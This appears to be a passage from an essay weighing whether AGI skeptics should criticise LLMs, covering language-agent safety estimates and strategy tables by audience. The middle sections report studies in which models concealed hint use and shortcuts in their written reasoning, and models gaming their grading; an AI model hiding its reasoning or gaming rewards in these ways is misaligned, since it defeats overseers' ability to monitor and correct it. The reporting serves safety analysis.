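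The tax would also miss the people it is meant for. Byrnes expects AGI to come from researchers who try out small models and post the results online, and he thinks regulating them is too unlikely to be worth discussing. They would have little income to tax. If he is right that one gaming chip is enough for AGI, diverting money doesn't help either, and the plan works only if it diverts the right people.

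Another commenter objected that LLMs may themselves be part of the dangerous system. On this view, it is fairly easy to give an LLM agency and the ability to direct its own learning, so every improvement in LLMs brings AGI nearer. Encouraging work on LLMs therefore makes sense only to someone who is confident that they are a dead end and that they won't help anyone find a better approach. The results of 2026 make the second condition particularly hard to believe, because AI now does a good deal of the work at the companies that would be looking for one.

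### Encouraging LLMs as a safer kind of AI

Another reason to favour LLMs applies even if they do lead to AGI. In 2023 many people hoped that advanced AI would take the form of language agents, in which an ordinary program calls an LLM repeatedly and stores the agent's goals, beliefs and plans in text files. Two philosophers, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, argued that such agents would be much easier to control than other AI. For example, researchers once trained a robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over instead. People could give a language agent the goal in English, and an LLM can distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it. They could also read the agent's plans.

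Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini started from an earlier estimate of the risk that people would permanently lose control to AGI. The estimate multiplies four probabilities: that safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI, that some systems then seek power, that they permanently disempower humanity, and that this is a catastrophe.

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 10%

They thought that language agents made the first and third much less likely and the second somewhat less so. If "much" means a tenth and "somewhat" means half, the risk becomes

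0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05%

With gentler cuts it comes to 1.9 percent. They chose the cuts for illustration, so the results measure only how optimistic they were.

Christiano also thought language agents unusually safe, partly because every step is one that a person could understand and approve. He added a reason why working on them early might not cost much time. Easy improvements that people make now are no longer available to make in a rush later. If speeding up AI by one day now gives back d days later, and a later day is worth v days now because safety research will then be far more productive, the net gain in today's days is

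d × v − 1

His guesses were 0.5 for d and 2 for v, which make the gain zero. He regarded anything from 0 to 0.9 as reasonable for d, so the result could range from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. He leaned slightly toward thinking the gain was positive. Even so, he strongly discouraged speeding up language agents to improve safety, because capability researchers would find the improvements anyway.

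The argument depends on models' written reasoning being an accurate record of why they act, and the evidence for this has weakened since 2023. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini weren't worried by an experiment in which older models used a hint in the prompt and then made up other reasons for their answer, because they couldn't reproduce the result with GPT-4. In 2025 Anthropic researchers ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

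Training can make the record even less reliable. Google reported in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, that it had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61 percent fewer shortcuts, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. So the written reasoning was informative until training gave the model an incentive to leave things out. Google says it doesn't penalise what its models write there, but a less careful company might.

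The designs have changed too. A critic of Christiano's post predicted in 2023 that developers would soon train whole agents on long tasks by reinforcement learning, which would make them much harder to inspect. Christiano expected such training to make only a marginal difference. The critic was right about the training, though Christiano was right that models would rely increasingly on reasoning in words. That reliance may be weakening, since a model has to write down less if it can think longer silently. One LessWrong reader wrote in the autumn of 2026 that OpenAI's Astra allegedly passes its work through the same layers repeatedly, which would let it take about 240 steps of thought before writing a word, compared with 80 to 120 for earlier models.

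According to Forbes Australia, Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, because training rewards models for high scores and they are learning to game the grading. In 2023 he thought language agents might become as useful as people before this became a serious problem.

LLMs could still be safer than the alternative. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to be far more inclined to scheme and deceive than LLMs are, and it would learn by changing its weights, where nobody can read what it has learned. An LLM that conceals a third of its shortcuts still reveals the rest in its reasoning. This is a reason to study that reasoning and keep it honest, but not to sell more LLMs, because the sales also pay for the training that makes the reasoning less reliable.

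### What other people do with the criticism

Byrnes wants AGI to come later, but he thinks many campaigns for delay may not be helping, because they are mostly about LLMs and researchers trying to replace LLMs can agree with them. In *Foom & Doom 1* he imagines these researchers telling the campaigners, "I don't like LLMs either!" and concluding that everyone is on the same team. He says that almost everyone he can think of who is trying to replace LLMs already describes the work in safety terms, as research on "robustness", "adaptability" or "controllability". He believes that they are sincere but mistaken, and that they will persuade their colleagues and regulators as they have persuaded themselves.

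Campaigning on the slogan that LLMs are unreliable invites someone to build a more reliable AI, which could also be more capable. A campaign against AGI of any kind doesn't have this problem, and Byrnes thinks such outreach is worthwhile even though it would delay AGI only slightly.

Criticism of LLMs can also make people feel safe. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* is aimed at readers who accept that AGI needs a new method and conclude that AGI is too distant to worry about. That doesn't follow, because the new method could arrive within a few years. In the autumn of 2026, a LessWrong writer who often criticizes LLMs complained that people keep drawing this conclusion. The writer expects that if LLMs fail, the dangerous period will be shorter and more sudden.

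The press can spread the same false comfort. In October 2026, TechRadar chose as its quote of the day a two-year-old remark by Chollet that OpenAI had set back AGI by five to ten years. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presented it as a criticism of the industry's overindulgence in LLMs. Chollet regrets the delay, but a reader who fears AGI could easily take the remark as good news, and a reader new to the subject could take it as proof that there is nothing to fear.

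### Relying on other people's mistakes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle of differential technological development calls for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. It gives much better support to promoting safety research, including research that uses LLMs, than to the diversion plan. Even if LLMs are harmless and their successor isn't, LLMs don't protect anyone from the successor merely by being less dangerous. Safety research helps whether or not LLMs lead to AGI.

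In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom was also wary of what he called second-guessing, or choosing a policy because you expect others to respond to it irrationally. The diversion plan does this, since it works only as long as companies keep misjudging LLMs. Those companies have more reason than anyone to notice their mistake. The plan's supporters must also hide their motives from the people they are encouraging. If the plan fails, the companies will have more money and more experienced staff to pursue whatever comes next.

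### What to say, and to whom

The right advice for a skeptic depends on their goal, how likely they think deep learning is to lead to AGI, and who is listening. In the invented example, a consensus against deep learning brings AGI nearly six years closer if the probability that deep learning leads to AGI is 10 percent, but delays it if that probability is above 58 percent. The table covers only what a skeptic could honestly say, so it leaves out insincere praise of LLMs and exaggerated doubts about them.

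| Goal, and chance given to deep learning | Researchers | Investors | Public | Lawmakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants AGI soon, 10% | Speak, and name an alternative | Speak, but offer an alternative to fund | Little to gain | Ask for grants for neglected methods |
| Wants AGI soon, 80% | Describe the gaps, but don't urge people to leave | Don't scare them off | Little to gain | Ask for support for both |
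| Fears AGI, 10% | State the conclusion, but keep the technical reasons private | Share doubts, but recommend no rival | Say that the danger may come suddenly from another method | Say that limits on data centres may not be enough |
| Fears AGI, 80% | Speak freely | Speak freely | Say that present methods may be enough for AGI | Support limits on large training runs |

The advice about persuading researchers reverses as the probability that deep learning is the wrong approach rises from 10 to 80 percent, and it reverses in opposite directions for the two goals. Researchers who change their minds mostly stay in AI and try something else, so persuading them helps to find an alternative if one is needed. Investors can leave AI altogether, which would take money from the alternatives too, so the advice about them depends more on where their money would go next than on the probability.

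Lawmakers, more than any other audience, need candour from skeptics who fear AGI. Byrnes estimates that once the new method for building AGI is known, tens of thousands of people or groups will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. Monitoring a few giant data centres would then achieve little, and legislators who have heard only about LLMs would not know that.

The 58 percent threshold rests on invented numbers, and other plausible numbers lower it to about 40 percent. Anyone who gives deep learning a 40 to 60 percent chance therefore has no clear reason based on timing to speak or stay silent, but they can still be candid for the sake of better safety research.

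The effect on AGI's timing is a reason to stay quiet only for skeptics who fear AGI and are nearly sure that deep learning is a dead end. Even for them, a single essay matters little. If it brought the field one-thousandth of the way to a consensus that deep learning is the wrong approach, it would bring AGI about two days closer. A detailed recipe for the missing method could speed up AGI far more, so these skeptics should keep it to themselves.
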